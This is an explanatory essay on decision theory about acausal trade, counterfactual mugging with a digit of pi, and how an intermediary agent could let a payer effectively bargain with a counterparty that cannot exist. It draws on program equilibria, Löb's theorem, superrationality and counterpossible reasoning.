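# Acausal trade through an intermediary: can an agent bargain with a counterparty it knows does not exist?

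## The question, and the ideas needed to follow it

Acausal trade is a deal between agents who cannot affect or contact each other, each acting on a prediction of what the other does. *Acausal trade*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for effective altruists, calls it a speculative form of cooperation, and much of the writing about it is in forum posts and comments. An agent may have to decide whether to make a sacrifice for a partner whose existence it can only guess at. One cautious rule is to trade only with agents who might exist. The question is whether an agent that follows this rule can still be led to serve someone it knows does not exist.

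The question belongs to decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and what it wants.

### Trading without contact

Stuart Armstrong (2017) gives a simple model in the opening post of his series *Acausal trade*. There are N rooms, and the agent in room i exists with probability p_i. That agent wants to maximise a utility u_i, a number measuring how well things go by its own standards, and it can act only inside its own room. It may choose to lower u_i to raise the utility u_j of an agent in another room. The agents never interact, and they may not know how many rooms there are or what the other agents want.

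Armstrong keeps N finite and sets aside the problem of comparing one agent's utility with another's, so a fair deal is one in which both sides gain the same amount. He also excludes trade before existence, which means that an agent that maximises u_i has no obligation to increase u_j just because it could have turned out to maximise u_j. He warns that dropping this last assumption could change acausal trade radically.

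Suppose there are two rooms, and the agent in each can give up 1 unit of its own utility to create 10 units for the other. Suppose also that each gives if, and only if, it predicts that the other would give. The agent in room 1 knows that it exists and assigns probability p_2 to the existence of the agent in room 2. Its expected gain from giving is 10p_2 − 1 units. If p_2 is one half, it gains 4 units in expectation, and if p_2 is one tenth, it breaks even. If p_2 is zero, it loses 1 unit, and it would still lose 1 unit if the return were a million instead of 10.

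The calculation assumes that each agent can predict the other. Ordinary traders can rely on reputation, retaliation or a court. The article on acausal trade at LessWrong, the forum where many of these ideas took shape, notes that agents who cannot interact have none of these. Each side keeps to the deal because it knows the other can forecast its behaviour. An agent might plan to accept the benefit and back out at the last moment, but a good enough forecaster would foresee this and withhold the benefit.

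The standard illustration is Newcomb's problem, which Robert Nozick restated for Martin Gardner's column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* (1974). A being with an excellent record of predicting people's choices sets out two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1 million or nothing. A player may take both boxes or only the second. The being has put the million in the second box only if it predicted that the player would take that box alone. Players who take only the second box therefore almost always leave with $1 million, although their choice doesn't move any money or send the being a message.

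Not everyone accepts that this is a reason to take one box. The being has already filled the second box or left it empty, and in either case a player who takes both gets $1,000 more. Of the first 148 readers who wrote to the magazine, 89 favoured taking one box and 37 favoured taking both. Nozick leaned towards taking both. He imagined a man who would prefer a scholar's life but chooses baseball, because scholarly leanings are a sign that he has inherited a fatal gene from his father. The man's choice of career changes the evidence about who his father was, but it doesn't change his father or his genes.

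Someone persuaded by that example will probably say the same about acausal trade: a gift made in room 1 may be a sign that the agent in room 2 is generous, but it does not make that agent generous. This is the view of causal decision theory, on which an agent should count only what its act causes. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) describes the theory as probably the most popular version of expected utility maximisation, but also constructs two scenarios in which an agent following it voluntarily loses money. Acausal trade therefore depends on the contested view that an agent should count more than what its act causes. The rest of this report assumes that view, since without it there would be no acausal deals to discuss, whether or not the counterparty exists.

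### Paying for an outcome that did not happen

In Newcomb's problem, the player does not know what the second box contains. Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009) removes that kind of uncertainty. A predictor called Omega, known to be perfectly honest, tells an agent that it has just tossed a fair coin. The coin came up tails, so Omega asks for $100. On heads, Omega would have given the agent $10,000, but only if it predicted the agent would hand over the $100 on tails. The agent had no warning of the game and will never meet Omega again.

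The two policies open to the agent have the following values, if utility is linear in dollars and Omega predicts without error.

| Policy | If heads | If tails | Value before the toss | Value after tails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay when asked | +$10,000 | −$100 | +$4,950 | −$100 |
| Refuse when asked | $0 | $0 | $0 | $0 |

The $4,950 is half of $10,000 minus half of $100. The paying policy is clearly better ex ante, meaning before anyone knows how the coin lands. But once the coin has landed tails, paying costs $100 and brings in nothing.

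An updating agent takes the second valuation. It has learned that the coin fell tails, so it gives heads a probability of zero and no longer counts the $10,000. An updateless agent pays, because it follows the policy that looked best before it learned which situation it was in. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing to pay. Evidential decision theory tells an agent to choose the act that would be the best news about the world. It recommends taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but here the agent already knows the coin fell tails, so paying would bring no good news.

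The argument for paying is based on what sort of agent one would want to be. One reply to Nesov's post describes the other branch, in which Omega says that it would have paid $10,000 but predicted a refusal. Anyone in that position would wish to have been the sort of person who pays, and that sort of person pays when the coin falls the other way. In a later post in the *Acausal trade* series, Armstrong (2017) agrees that an agent that thinks about such games beforehand should change itself into one that pays, and he expects any reasonable agent to do so early. But he denies that the argument applies to an agent that first hears of the game after the coin has landed, because that agent has been lucky and he sees no profit in undoing the luck.

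Another objection in the replies concerns the agent's initial credences, the probabilities it gave to statements at the outset. A second predictor, No-mega, might give $10,000 to exactly those people who would refuse Omega. Suppose an agent will meet No-mega with probability q and Omega otherwise. At the usual stakes, the paying policy is worth $4,950 × (1 − q) in advance and the refusing policy is worth $10,000 × q, so paying is better only while q is below about 0.33. An updateless agent cannot drop No-mega from the calculation after meeting Omega, because that would be updating. It should therefore pay only if its initial credences made Omega sufficiently more likely than No-mega.

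In a postscript, Nesov stipulates that the coin gives the same result in the overwhelming majority of branches of reality, as the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics describes them. Without this stipulation, the coin might fall heads in another branch, where a copy of the agent collects the money, and the agent could justify paying $100 as a way to make that real copy rich.

### A coin and a digit of pi

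Even with that stipulation, the coin could have landed heads. Nesov's later post *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* (2009) replaces the coin with a digit of pi. Omega reports that the 10,000th decimal digit is 8 and asks for $100 because 8 is even. If the digit had been odd, Omega would have given $10,000 to an agent it predicted would pay in the even case.

Before anyone does the computation, this looks like the same bet. An agent can be uncertain about a mathematical fact it has not worked out, which is usually called logical uncertainty. *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction* (Yuan, 2016) uses the example of the 10^100th digit of pi. A person asked for it on the spot can do little better than give each of the ten possible values a credence of about 1/10. Five of the ten digits are even, so the credence in "even" is about one half, and the paying policy is again worth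 $4,950 in advance. The difference is that heads was still possible before the coin landed tails, whereas computing the digit shows that either "even" or "odd" was never possible.

Nesov thinks it is a false intuition that a coin could land either way while a logical truth could not, and he means his example to destroy it. He supports this partly by suggesting that we treat the position of the digit as the random element. If Omega had picked the position by chance, the parity of the digit there would behave just like a coin toss. That is true, but it changes the case, because Omega could then really have picked a different digit and found it odd. When the position is fixed, there is no such possibility, and it becomes hard to say what an agent in the "odd" case would do.

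*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* (2012) gives the argument for ignoring the contrast. It imagines an AI system that must write a successor program to face Omega. The system cannot compute the digit, but the successor will be able to. The system only has to decide whether the successor pays if asked, which amounts to accepting or declining a bet that wins $10,000 if the digit has one parity and loses $100 if it has the other. A system willing to bet on digits of pi at even odds should accept. If an agent with a good decision theory always does what it would have committed itself to doing, the successor should then pay even when it has a proof that the digit has the losing parity. The post presents this result as startling, because by the same reasoning an agent might go on accepting bargains that help its copies in worlds where 2 + 2 = 5.

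Much seems to depend on how hard the fact is to compute. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* (2013), from a Machine Intelligence Research Institute meeting, holds that an agent too weak to compute the logical coin should agree to pay. At the other extreme, Armstrong has Omega base the game on whether 17 × 19 equals 323. An agent might be unsure for a moment, but he thinks it is sensible to check the product, which is 323, before rushing into a commitment.

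The clearest statement of the contrast between coin and digit is in a discussion under Wei Dai's *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* (2012). Dai imagines an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips. Omega has computed the millionth digit of pi, found it odd, and given this agent control of a universe that can hold either 10^10 paperclips or 10^20 staples. Had the digit been even, Omega would have given an agent that cares only about staples control of a universe that could hold either 10^20 paperclips or 10^10 staples. Before the digit was known, both agents would have gained from promising that whichever got control would give it to the other. The staples agent now asks the paperclip agent for control of the universe.

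One commenter replies that an agent learns from a coin toss where it is among possible worlds, all of which it may still value, but can learn from a calculation that some of those worlds do not exist and deserve no weight. The staples agent who asks for the universe exists, but the one with 10^20 paperclips to give does not, so the other side has "nothing of value to offer". The same commenter later wavered and admitted to being confused about the problem, so the matter is not settled, but the distinction is still the right one to use here. With a coin, someone can always suspect that the agent who saw heads exists in another branch or another possible world, and Armstrong points out that if such worlds were real, dealing with their inhabitants would be ordinary acausal trade. A digit of pi rules this out because it has the same value in every branch and every possible world.

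### Why a direct deal fails

We can now be more precise about the rule of trading only with agents who might exist. According to LessWrong's article, acausal trade requires each side to infer some probability that a suitable partner exists. In Armstrong's rooms, an agent multiplies the gain it can expect from a partner by the probability that the partner is there. An agent that has computed the digit assigns zero probability to the agent on the other side of the calculation, so any reward that agent might promise adds nothing to the expected gain. The absent agent may have every reason to want the payment, but it can't do anything in return because it isn't in any room.

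An agent that was updateless about mathematics as well as coins would pay Omega without a deal, because it would still follow the policy that looked best before it knew the digit. The question therefore matters only for a payer that updates on the proof and no longer treats the absent agent as a possible trading partner. Such a payer will refuse the absent agent's offer, but it has no similar reason to refuse an offer from a third agent that exists and has not yet worked out the digit.

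## Laying out the chain: who exists, who believes what, who pays whom

The third agent comes from a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion of AI alignment. In *Transitive negotiations with counterfactual agents*, Garrabrant (2016) observes that an agent that trades only with agents it thinks might exist can still, in effect, trade with one it knows does not exist. It only has to believe that there is a middleman who thinks the absent agent might exist. Garrabrant presents this as a minor point, but one that may matter for bargaining and for problems like the counterfactual mugging. The post is a few short paragraphs long and sets no prices, and the forum lists no comments on it, so a reader has to work out most of the details.

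### Two agents in place of one

Garrabrant's example is a counterfactual mugging about the millionth digit of pi. If the digit is odd, Omega asks for $1. If it is even, Omega hands over $1,000, but only if it predicts that the agent asked in the odd case would pay. The digit is in fact odd.

In Nesov's versions of the problem, a single agent faces both cases. Garrabrant treats the agent in the two cases as two separate agents, and admits that this is not standard. Agent A, the payer, has a proof in its memory that the digit is odd, and Omega asks it for the dollar. Agent B, the counterparty, has a proof in its memory that the digit is even and would collect the $1,000, but B does not exist because the digit is odd.

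The usual argument for paying relies on the agent seeing the reward as money it might have had itself. Splitting the agent into A and B makes this argument much less persuasive, because A would pay the dollar and B would receive the reward. Even if A cares about B, it has a proof that B doesn't exist, so any reason for A to pay must come from someone else.

Garrabrant adds that Omega does not simulate B. This matters because a sufficiently detailed simulation of B might count as an agent, in which case B would exist inside Omega and A could deal with it directly. Omega does not need to simulate B, since the reward depends on what A would do and B has no choice for Omega to predict.

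Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* briefly considers a different kind of third party. An agent that knew about the game in advance could sign a contract under which it loses $1,000 if it refuses Omega the $100. If the coin then landed tails, the agent would pay the $100 to avoid losing $1,000. But Nesov's agent first hears of the game after the toss, when it no longer has a reason to sign. Similarly, A already has its proof, so it would turn down any contract that threatened it with a penalty, though it would accept a reward.

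### Who thinks whom might exist

Agent C, the intermediary, can offer that reward. C exists whether the digit is odd or even. It knows that exactly one of A and B exists, but it hasn't computed the digit, so it gives each a 50% chance. A knows that C exists, and B would too if it existed.

| | A exists? | B exists? | C exists? |
|---|---|---|---|
| According to A | Yes | No | Yes |
| According to B, if there were a B | No | Yes | Yes |
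| According to C | 50% | 50% | Yes |
| In fact | Yes | No | Yes |

The cautious rule allows a deal only when each side thinks the other might exist. A and C satisfy it because A is certain that C exists, and C has a credence of one half that A exists. B and C satisfy it for the same reason. A and B do not satisfy it, since each would be certain that the other does not exist. The deals between B and C and between C and A therefore form a chain, a series of deals in which every agent trades only with agents it thinks might exist.

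A can trade without changing its beliefs. It knows that B doesn't exist, but it also knows that C doesn't know this, so it can expect C to act as though B might exist and pay. If C offers A more than a dollar for giving Omega a dollar, A can even accept without having heard of B. C's task is harder because it pays A in the hope of collecting from B, so it needs beliefs about both.

The chain differs here from the bargaining problem that Wei Dai built on the same digit. *A Problem About Bargaining and Logical Uncertainty* also considers parties with different goals who are programming an AI. They could agree now on how much weight each set of goals gets, although the weights may look wrong once they know more mathematics. They could leave the weights for the AI to settle when it has the facts. Or they could bargain "under the pretense that they know even less than they actually do", as the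 staples agent in Dai's story wants the paperclip agent to do. Nobody in Garrabrant's example has to pretend, because A relies on its proof and would refuse any offer from B, and C really is ignorant of the digit.

C's credence of one half depends on how Omega chose the digit. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging and Logical Uncertainty* pointed out that if Omega had known the digit beforehand, it would have a reliable way to extract money. Someone replied that Omega is not trying to win, and that its decision to run the game does not depend on the game's details. How Omega chose the digit matters more to C than to A, which already knows the digit. If Omega ran the game only for digits it knew to be odd, no agent like B would ever exist, and C would be wrong to give B a 50% chance of existing, even though C had made no mistake about pi.

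### A ring of benefits

C makes two deals. It agrees to represent B in negotiations with A, for a price, and it pays A to give Omega the dollar. Five symbols are enough to describe them:

- k is what it costs A to do as Omega asks, here $1.
- g is what B gains if Omega predicts that A will pay, here $1,000.
- a is what C pays A.
- b is what B pays C.
- p is C's credence that the digit is even, here one half.

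For convenience, this section refers to an odd world and an even world, although only the odd one is possible. The transfers in each world are as follows.

| Transfer | Amount | Where it happens |
|---|---|---|
| C to A | a | Odd world |
| A to Omega | k | Odd world |
| Omega to B | g | Even world |
| B to C | b | Even world |

A's payment to Omega benefits B, B's payment benefits C, and C's payment benefits A, so no agent gets its money from the agent it helps.

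Acausal trade is usually a direct exchange of favours between two parties, each of which thinks the other might have been in a position to help. LessWrong's article on acausal trade gives the example of two programs, one with a goal for which time is the most valuable resource and the other with a goal for which space is. If the time-seeking program finds itself in an environment where space is plentiful, it can achieve little for itself, so it may run the space-seeking program instead. The space-seeking program does the same for it in the reverse case. A and B could not arrange such an exchange, because A already knows that B will never be in a position to help it, so the return on A's favour has to come from C.

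Each payment depends on the other two. C doesn't care whether Omega gets a dollar. It wants A to pay only because B would reward C for arranging it. If C expected nothing from B, it would offer A nothing, and A would refuse to pay Omega. Omega would predict the refusal, so B would have no $1,000 to pay C from.

The payments are also split between two worlds. In the odd world, C pays A and A pays Omega. In the even world, Omega pays B and B pays C. Of the three agents, only C exists in both worlds, and it pays in the odd world what it hopes to recover in the even one, so it cannot wait for B's money before paying A. All three must act on predictions of what the others would do, because A and B cannot communicate and C can never see both of them keep their side of the deal.

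B in particular would have a reason to cheat, since it would gain b by keeping the whole $1,000. But if C predicted that, C would not have hired A, and there would be no $1,000 to keep.

### A ledger for one set of prices

Suppose, for illustration, that C pays A $300 (a = 300) and B pays C $600 (b = 600), though other prices would also work. Suppose too that utility is linear in dollars, that no money is lost in transfers, and that C pays only where A exists. Each party then ends up with the following.

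| | Odd world (actual) | Even world |
|---|---|---|
| A | +$299 | Does not exist |
| B | Does not exist | +$400 |
| C | −$300 | +$600 |
| Omega | +$1 | −$1,000 |

A receives $300 and gives Omega $1. B would receive $1,000 and give C $600. C either loses $300 or gains $600. At a credence of one half, its expected gain is 0.5 × 600 − 0.5 × 300 = $150. All three agents therefore do better, by their own estimates, than they would without the chain.

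C has in effect bet on the digit, like the AI system in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?*. C wins $600 if the digit is even and loses $300 if it is odd, which is attractive to anyone who thinks the two are equally likely. The bet is unusual only because two agents are on the other side. A keeps the stake if C loses, and B pays the winnings if C wins.

But the digit is odd, so only the left-hand column shows what happens. C loses $300. B receives nothing, because B does not exist and Omega never pays out the $1,000. Omega keeps the dollar. Both columns add up to zero, so the agents as a group can gain only from Omega, which gives nothing in the odd world. A and C together are $1 worse off than if they had ignored B, and A's $299 profit comes entirely from C.

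Some agent had to bear this loss. In the ordinary counterfactual mugging, the agent that pays bears it, and knows this when it hands over the money. Here A is compensated 300 times over, and C bears the loss because it agreed to the deal when it still looked like a good gamble. The chain works by moving the cost from an agent that knows the payment is futile to one that doesn't.

A reply to *Counterfactual Mugging* gives a more everyday example of taking a risk on someone else's behalf. A company selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize has two left, one of which must win. Its van stops at a house whose owner is out, and a neighbour, Bob, buys one of the tickets for the owner. It loses, and Bob asks for his $100 back. One reader thought the owner owed Bob the money, and another noted that the ticket had been worth $5,000 when Bob bought it. Like Bob, C made a sensible purchase for someone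 who wasn't there. Bob can ask for his money when the owner comes home, but when C's purchase turns out badly, the agent it was acting for does not exist, so C has nobody to ask for its $300.

C therefore needs $300 of its own. According to LessWrong's article, a weaker party can trade with a stronger one only if it can do something worthwhile for it. Without money, C would have nothing to offer A. C must also be able to make its payment conditional on A's existence. If it had to spend the $300 in both worlds, its gain in the even world would fall from $600 to $300, and its expected gain would be zero.

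C's willingness to deal is reasonable as a general practice, even though this particular deal is mathematically certain to lose money. C would lose every time if it repeated the deal on this same digit, whereas with a fresh coin toss it would lose only about half the time. But C cannot tell in advance which digits are losing ones. If it made the same arrangement for 100 different digits, each with its own payer and counterparty, and half the digits were even, it would pay out $15,000 over the odd digits and take in $30,000 over the even ones, where the counterparties are real.

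### What has to be true for the chain to work

The ledger takes several things for granted. A proposed chain of this kind goes through only if they hold:

- Omega predicts what A does when C is paying it, and would reward B whatever A's reason for giving up the dollar.
- A can tell what C offers, and C can tell whether A would keep its side.
- C can work out what B would do, even though B cannot exist.
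- B would pay C even after receiving the $1,000.
- C's payment to A is larger than k, and B's payment to C is smaller than g.
- C's expected income from B is larger than its expected payment to A.
- C exists whether the digit is odd or even, and has the means to pay A.
- C does not know the digit when it acts, or else it is bound to keep its side after finding out.
- In a longer chain, the agents on every link think each other might exist, and every intermediary expects to gain.
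- For the result to count as a bargain with B, A's payment must depend on what B would do, and not merely on what C believes about B.

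## Checking what each party can predict, including a party that cannot exist

B cannot make an offer because it doesn't exist, so C has to predict which terms B would accept and then act as though B had accepted them. A's task is easier because it only has to predict what C will do.

At the prices used so far, C can reason that B would rather keep $400 than get nothing, and that A would gladly give up a dollar for $300. A can follow the same reasoning and conclude, without being told, that $300 is on offer. The parties could disagree about what price is fair, but suppose for now that they all arrive at these figures.

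### Why every gift has to depend on another

Suppose C pays A $300 whatever A does. A then ends up with $300 if it keeps its dollar and $299 if it gives the dollar to Omega, so it keeps the dollar. Omega predicts this and would give B nothing, so C's money buys nothing. Similarly, if A gives Omega the dollar whatever C does, C can save its $300, and if C hires A without checking whether B would pay, B can keep the whole $1,000.

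Each agent therefore needs a conditional policy of giving only if it predicts that another party will keep its side. In a ring, the simplest such policy is for each agent to predict the one it hopes to receive something from. A gives if C would pay A, C pays if B would pay C, and B pays if A would give. C doesn't have to predict A directly, because A's refusal would change what B does. If A would keep its dollar, B would have no $1,000 and would not pay C. C predicts this and pays A nothing, so A ends up $299 worse off than if it had given the dollar.

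### Programs that read each other

Game theorists study rules of this kind by imagining that players send computer programs to act for them, and that each program can read the others' code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, credit Moshe Tennenholtz with the idea of a program equilibrium, a set of programs such that no player could do better by sending a different one. Their main example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Tennenholtz's program CliqueBot cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise. If both players send CliqueBot, both cooperate, and neither can gain by switching, because CliqueBot defects against every other program.

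CliqueBot is too brittle for the ring. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that two people who write slightly different versions of it will defect against each other. C cannot agree on the exact wording with B. The three agents also have different jobs, so we should expect their programs to differ.

It is safer for a program to look at what another program does and to ignore how it is written. Three one-line programs are then enough for the ring:

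```
def A():  give Omega $1 if C() pays, otherwise keep it
def B():  pay C $600 if A() gives, otherwise pay nothing
def C():  pay A $300 if B() pays, otherwise pay nothing
```

These programs never finish. To find out what A does, a computer must run C, which runs B, which runs A again, and so on without end. Having B check whether Omega's $1,000 has arrived doesn't break the loop, because when C models B, it must determine whether the modeled B has the money, and that depends on what A does.

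Cooper and colleagues describe a remedy that Oesterheld published in 2019. With some small probability ε, a program cooperates without simulating its opponent. Otherwise it simulates the opponent and does whatever the simulated opponent does. Two such programs may simulate each other many levels deep, but at some level one of them will cooperate without running a simulation. The program one level up then cooperates too, as does the program at every level above that, up to the real players.

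In the ring, it is enough to change C's program. Suppose that C pays A at once with probability 1/100 and runs B the rest of the time. Every lap of the ring passes through C, so the simulations end after about 300 runs on average, and all three agents give. Cheating is still a bad idea:

- If A keeps its dollar, C pays it only in the one case in a hundred where C doesn't look. That is worth $3 to A, compared with $299 for giving.
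- If B keeps its money, A gives only one time in a hundred, so B can expect $10 instead of $400.
- If C never pays, A never gives, and C gets nothing instead of an expected $150.

C can manage by simulating only B, but a cautious intermediary might want to check both of its partners, and the simple remedy then fails. As Cooper and colleagues explain, a program that simulates two others with probability 1 − ε starts 2 − 2ε new simulations on average, which leads to "a hydra of simulations". If ε is 1/100 and each of the three programs simulates both of the others, the process produces an average of about 926 simulations ten levels down. The chance that it ever stops is about 1%.

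Their solution is for each program to decide in advance how deeply to simulate the others. It draws a random number of steps and simulates the others as though they had drawn smaller numbers, so the depth falls at each level until every program acts without simulating. If the programs share a source of random numbers, they can reach any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others could force on it. The ring should not rely on a shared source, because nothing physical reaches both A and B. Without one, the result holds for games in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate amounts, one for each player's action. The ring has this form if utility is linear in dollars and B has $600 of its own to pay with. For instance, A's payoff is $300 if C pays, minus $1 if A gives, and B's action adds nothing to it directly. An intermediary that checks both partners is therefore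 also possible, at least in theory.

### Looking for a proof instead

A program can also avoid simulation. DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Critch, Dennis and Russell showed that two copies of DupocBot cooperate if the length limit is large enough, even though each must first prove that the other will cooperate, which seems to create the same regress as before. Duclaux and colleagues have since rebuilt the theory in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

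Löb's theorem, a result in logic, explains this. Suppose a formal system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable. Then, according to the theorem, the system can prove the statement itself.

The argument carries over to the ring. Let each agent give if it finds a proof that the agent it depends on gives, and let S be the statement that all three give. If S had a proof, A would find a proof that C gives, B would find one that A gives, and C would find one that B gives, so all three would give and S would be true. This implication can be proved in the system from the code of the three programs, so by Löb's theorem S can be proved too, and all three agents give. If the agents limit the length of the proofs they consider, the limit must be high enough for this argument to fit.

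Cooper and colleagues argue that if the other program is a large neural network, it may be hard or impossible to prove anything about what it will do, whereas one can always run it. For B, running the program also has difficulties, discussed below.

Both methods assume that programs can read each other. Duclaux and colleagues also consider programs that receive only a probability for each program the other side might be running. In their experiments with the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation increased as the programs learned more about each other. If they learn nothing, they are playing the ordinary game, where both defect.

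C may know a lot about B even though there is no B to inspect. If A and B are one agent facing two cases, as in Nesov's versions of the problem, they run the same program, and a C that knew this program would know most of what it needs about both. If B is a stranger, C can only guess. At the prices above, C stakes $300 at even odds to win $600, so it should go ahead only if it thinks that B, if real, is more likely than not to pay.

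### Seeing B through C

If A has to predict C's payment from C's code, it will also have to work out what B does, because that code runs B.

The series of posts that includes *counterfactual mechanism networks* gives a fictional example of a program that does this. Alice and Bob have each written a program to play a game for them. AliceBot bases its move on how an imaginary negotiation with BobBot would turn out. Bob took a different approach, so BobBot starts by imagining a different game. The copy of AliceBot in that game detects that the real AliceBot will ignore the result, and it stops with an error message. BobBot then uses a verification tool to trace the flow of information backwards through AliceBot's code. It finds that AliceBot's move depends on the negotiation, so it takes part. The two programs reach an agreement without any contact.

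The writer calls this "transitive logical line-of-sight". BobBot can see AliceBot, and AliceBot looks at the imaginary negotiation, so BobBot can see the negotiation too. In the ring, A can see C, and C looks at B, so A could find out that its $300 depends on what B would do and that B's payment depends on A.

*Counterfactual mechanism networks* extends the idea to networks of imaginary games, in which agents in one game base their behaviour on the results of others. These connections can form a loop, but a loop needs "a more sophisticated logical crystal ball than straightforward simulation". The same problem arose in the regress above, where plain simulation never ended and the agents needed either a small random chance or a proof.

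The story is weaker evidence than the theorems about DupocBot, because its writer stipulates that AliceBot is easy to analyse and that BobBot has a tool powerful enough to do it. But it does suggest that C should keep its code simple. A may not trade with an intermediary whose code is convoluted, even if the intermediary fully intends to keep its side of the deal, because A cannot tell that it does.

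### Correlation in place of prediction

*Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) gives an account of acausal cooperation that relies on similarity between agents and does not require them to read each other's code. It adapts Douglas Hofstadter's thought experiment in which 20 people receive the same letter. Each can reply with C, which gives every other participant $2, or D, which gives the person who chooses it $5. The participants care only about their own money and cannot communicate, but they know that they all think in similar ways.

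A participant gets $5 more by choosing D, whatever the others do. But each participant receives $38 if everyone chooses C and only $5 if everyone chooses D. Oesterheld thinks a participant should choose C because doing so makes it more likely that the other 19, who think similarly, will choose C too. Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. Oesterheld applies it to agents in distant parts of a very large universe who can never interact but may think similarly about whether to help one another.

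Oesterheld argues that we should benefit superrational agents even if they can do nothing for us, since our choice may correlate with the choices of other agents who can benefit us but whom we cannot benefit. His paper considers both circles of agents, where help can come back indirectly, and one-way hierarchies. In a hierarchy of three, for example, agent 1 can help agent 2 and agent 2 can help agent 3, but nobody can help in the other direction. Agent 2 may still help agent 3, which has nothing to offer in return, on the grounds that agent 1 probably reasons the same way and will help agent 2.

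Correlation is a weak basis for trade in the ring of A, B and C, though the ring looks like a natural case for it. A seems to need very little correlation. If giving up the dollar made C's payment more likely by just over a third of a percentage point, the extra chance of $300 would cover the dollar. But superrationality is a reason to help others, and A knows that its dollar helps nobody except Omega, not even C, since A has a proof that C will never collect anything from B. If A wanted its own kindness to be a sign of kindness in others, it would do better to help someone real. A has a reason to give Omega the dollar only if C pays specifically for that.

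C would need a much stronger correlation, because at these prices its payment has to make B's payment more likely by over 50 percentage points. B is an even harder case because it either has the $1,000 or doesn't by the time it has to pay C. If it has the money, its decision gives it no new evidence about whether A would give, so an updating B keeps all of it. B would pay only if it were updateless. Oesterheld favours building updatelessness into an agent's decision-making, so his cooperators might pay here, but correlation alone would not make them do so.

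He also observes that we usually have other evidence about how people will behave, which makes the evidence from our own choices less important. A is in this position if it has read C's program. Correlation may be more useful to C if it cannot read B's program and has to rely on the idea that agents like itself tend to honour such arrangements. Even then, correlation would support general helpfulness more readily than a $600 fee for a particular service, so the ring still needs conditional policies.

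### Supposing that an odd digit is even

If Omega had tossed a coin instead of consulting pi, C could model B without special difficulty. B would be the agent that saw heads, and C could ask what such an agent would do. B could look at the coin again, photograph it and question witnesses, and it would find heads every time. Although the coin landed tails, C can consistently describe what would have happened if it had landed heads.

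The digit has no such description. Because the digit is odd, no valid proof from true axioms can show that it is even, so B's proof either contains a mistake or uses a false axiom. C needs to know what B would do if the digit were even and the proof were sound, which is impossible. Philosophers call a claim about what would be the case if something impossible were true a counterpossible.

On the standard account, "if P were true, Q would be true" means that Q holds in the possible worlds most like ours in which P holds. If P is impossible, there are no such worlds, so every counterpossible (a conditional whose premise is impossible) is trivially true. "If the digit were even, B would pay C $600" and "if the digit were even, B would pay C nothing" would both be true. C could not tell a B that pays its debts from one that doesn't, and B's offer would have no content.

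The same trouble appears when a computer reasons about impossible suppositions by searching for proofs. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) give a simple example in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*. An agent has three options, High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1, and its entire program is an instruction to choose Low. A proof-based method rates each option by looking for proofs of what the agent would get if it chose it. One can prove that this agent doesn't choose Med. Since anything follows from a contradiction, one can then prove that if it chose Med, it would get 3. The method may therefore recommend Med, although Med is worth only 2. Similarly, a C with a proof that the digit is odd could prove that B would pay it a billion dollars if the digit were even.

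C doesn't have that proof, which gives it some protection. Readers of *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* discussed a rule for choosing between two impossible conditionals, which is to accept the one with the shorter proof. C can show that B pays if the digit is even just by reading B's program. Showing that B doesn't pay if the digit is even takes a very long calculation, because C would have to prove that the digit is odd and then derive the conclusion from the contradiction. The rule therefore gives the sensible answer, that B pays if the digit is even. It also suggests that C's search for proofs should be long enough to follow the programs of all three agents, but too short to settle the digit.

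One commenter objected that the rule could penalise an agent for something beyond its control. If someone found a short proof of the digit's parity, the agent might be unable to arrange an even shorter proof that it pays. Another reply was that a logical coin perhaps only works as a coin if it is harder to prove than simple facts about the agent. That reply seems good enough for the ring, because if the digit were that easy to work out, C would do so and have no reason to hire A.

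### Two philosophers on impossible suppositions

Proof length is a practical device, and it doesn't explain what C is supposing. Philosophers have debated this question in connection with functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed. Under this theory, an agent should consider what would happen if the mathematical function describing its decision-making gave a different output. But the function's output could not have been different, so the agent has to evaluate counterpossibles.

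Schwarz, in *On Functional Decision Theory*, knows of no good model for working out what would follow if a function gave a different output from the one it gives. He notes that mathematicians make impossible suppositions all the time, such as that there is a largest prime, but they do so to derive a contradiction. If functional decision theory works that way, anything would follow from supposing that the function gave another output, including that one of Newcomb's boxes contained a round square.

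He also doubts that an agent's probabilities would remain coherent. An agent that makes such a supposition is presumably still certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. If the axioms entail that the supposition is false, treating it as true breaks the rule that whatever follows from a certainty is itself certain. This objection applies to C as well, but it is not specific to C's model of B. A commenter on *Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* noticed that an agent already breaks the rule when it is sure of the axioms and gives the millionth digit a 50% chance of being odd. Anyone who lets C be unsure about the digit has therefore accepted this much incoherence, whether or not C models B.

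Schwarz also worries about what to hold fixed. If an agent supposes that its function gives a different answer to one problem, it isn't clear whether its answers to other problems change too. Similarly, C has to decide how much of mathematics to alter when it supposes that the digit is even.

One of Schwarz's suggestions helps C more than his objections hurt it. He asks why an agent shouldn't simply suppose that it is the kind of agent that chooses differently, since agents of that kind could exist. C can similarly ask what an agent with B's program would do if it had received $1,000 from Omega and was convinced that the digit was even. This question has a definite answer because agents can have false beliefs about mathematics. C can then separately assign a credence of one half to the digit actually being even.

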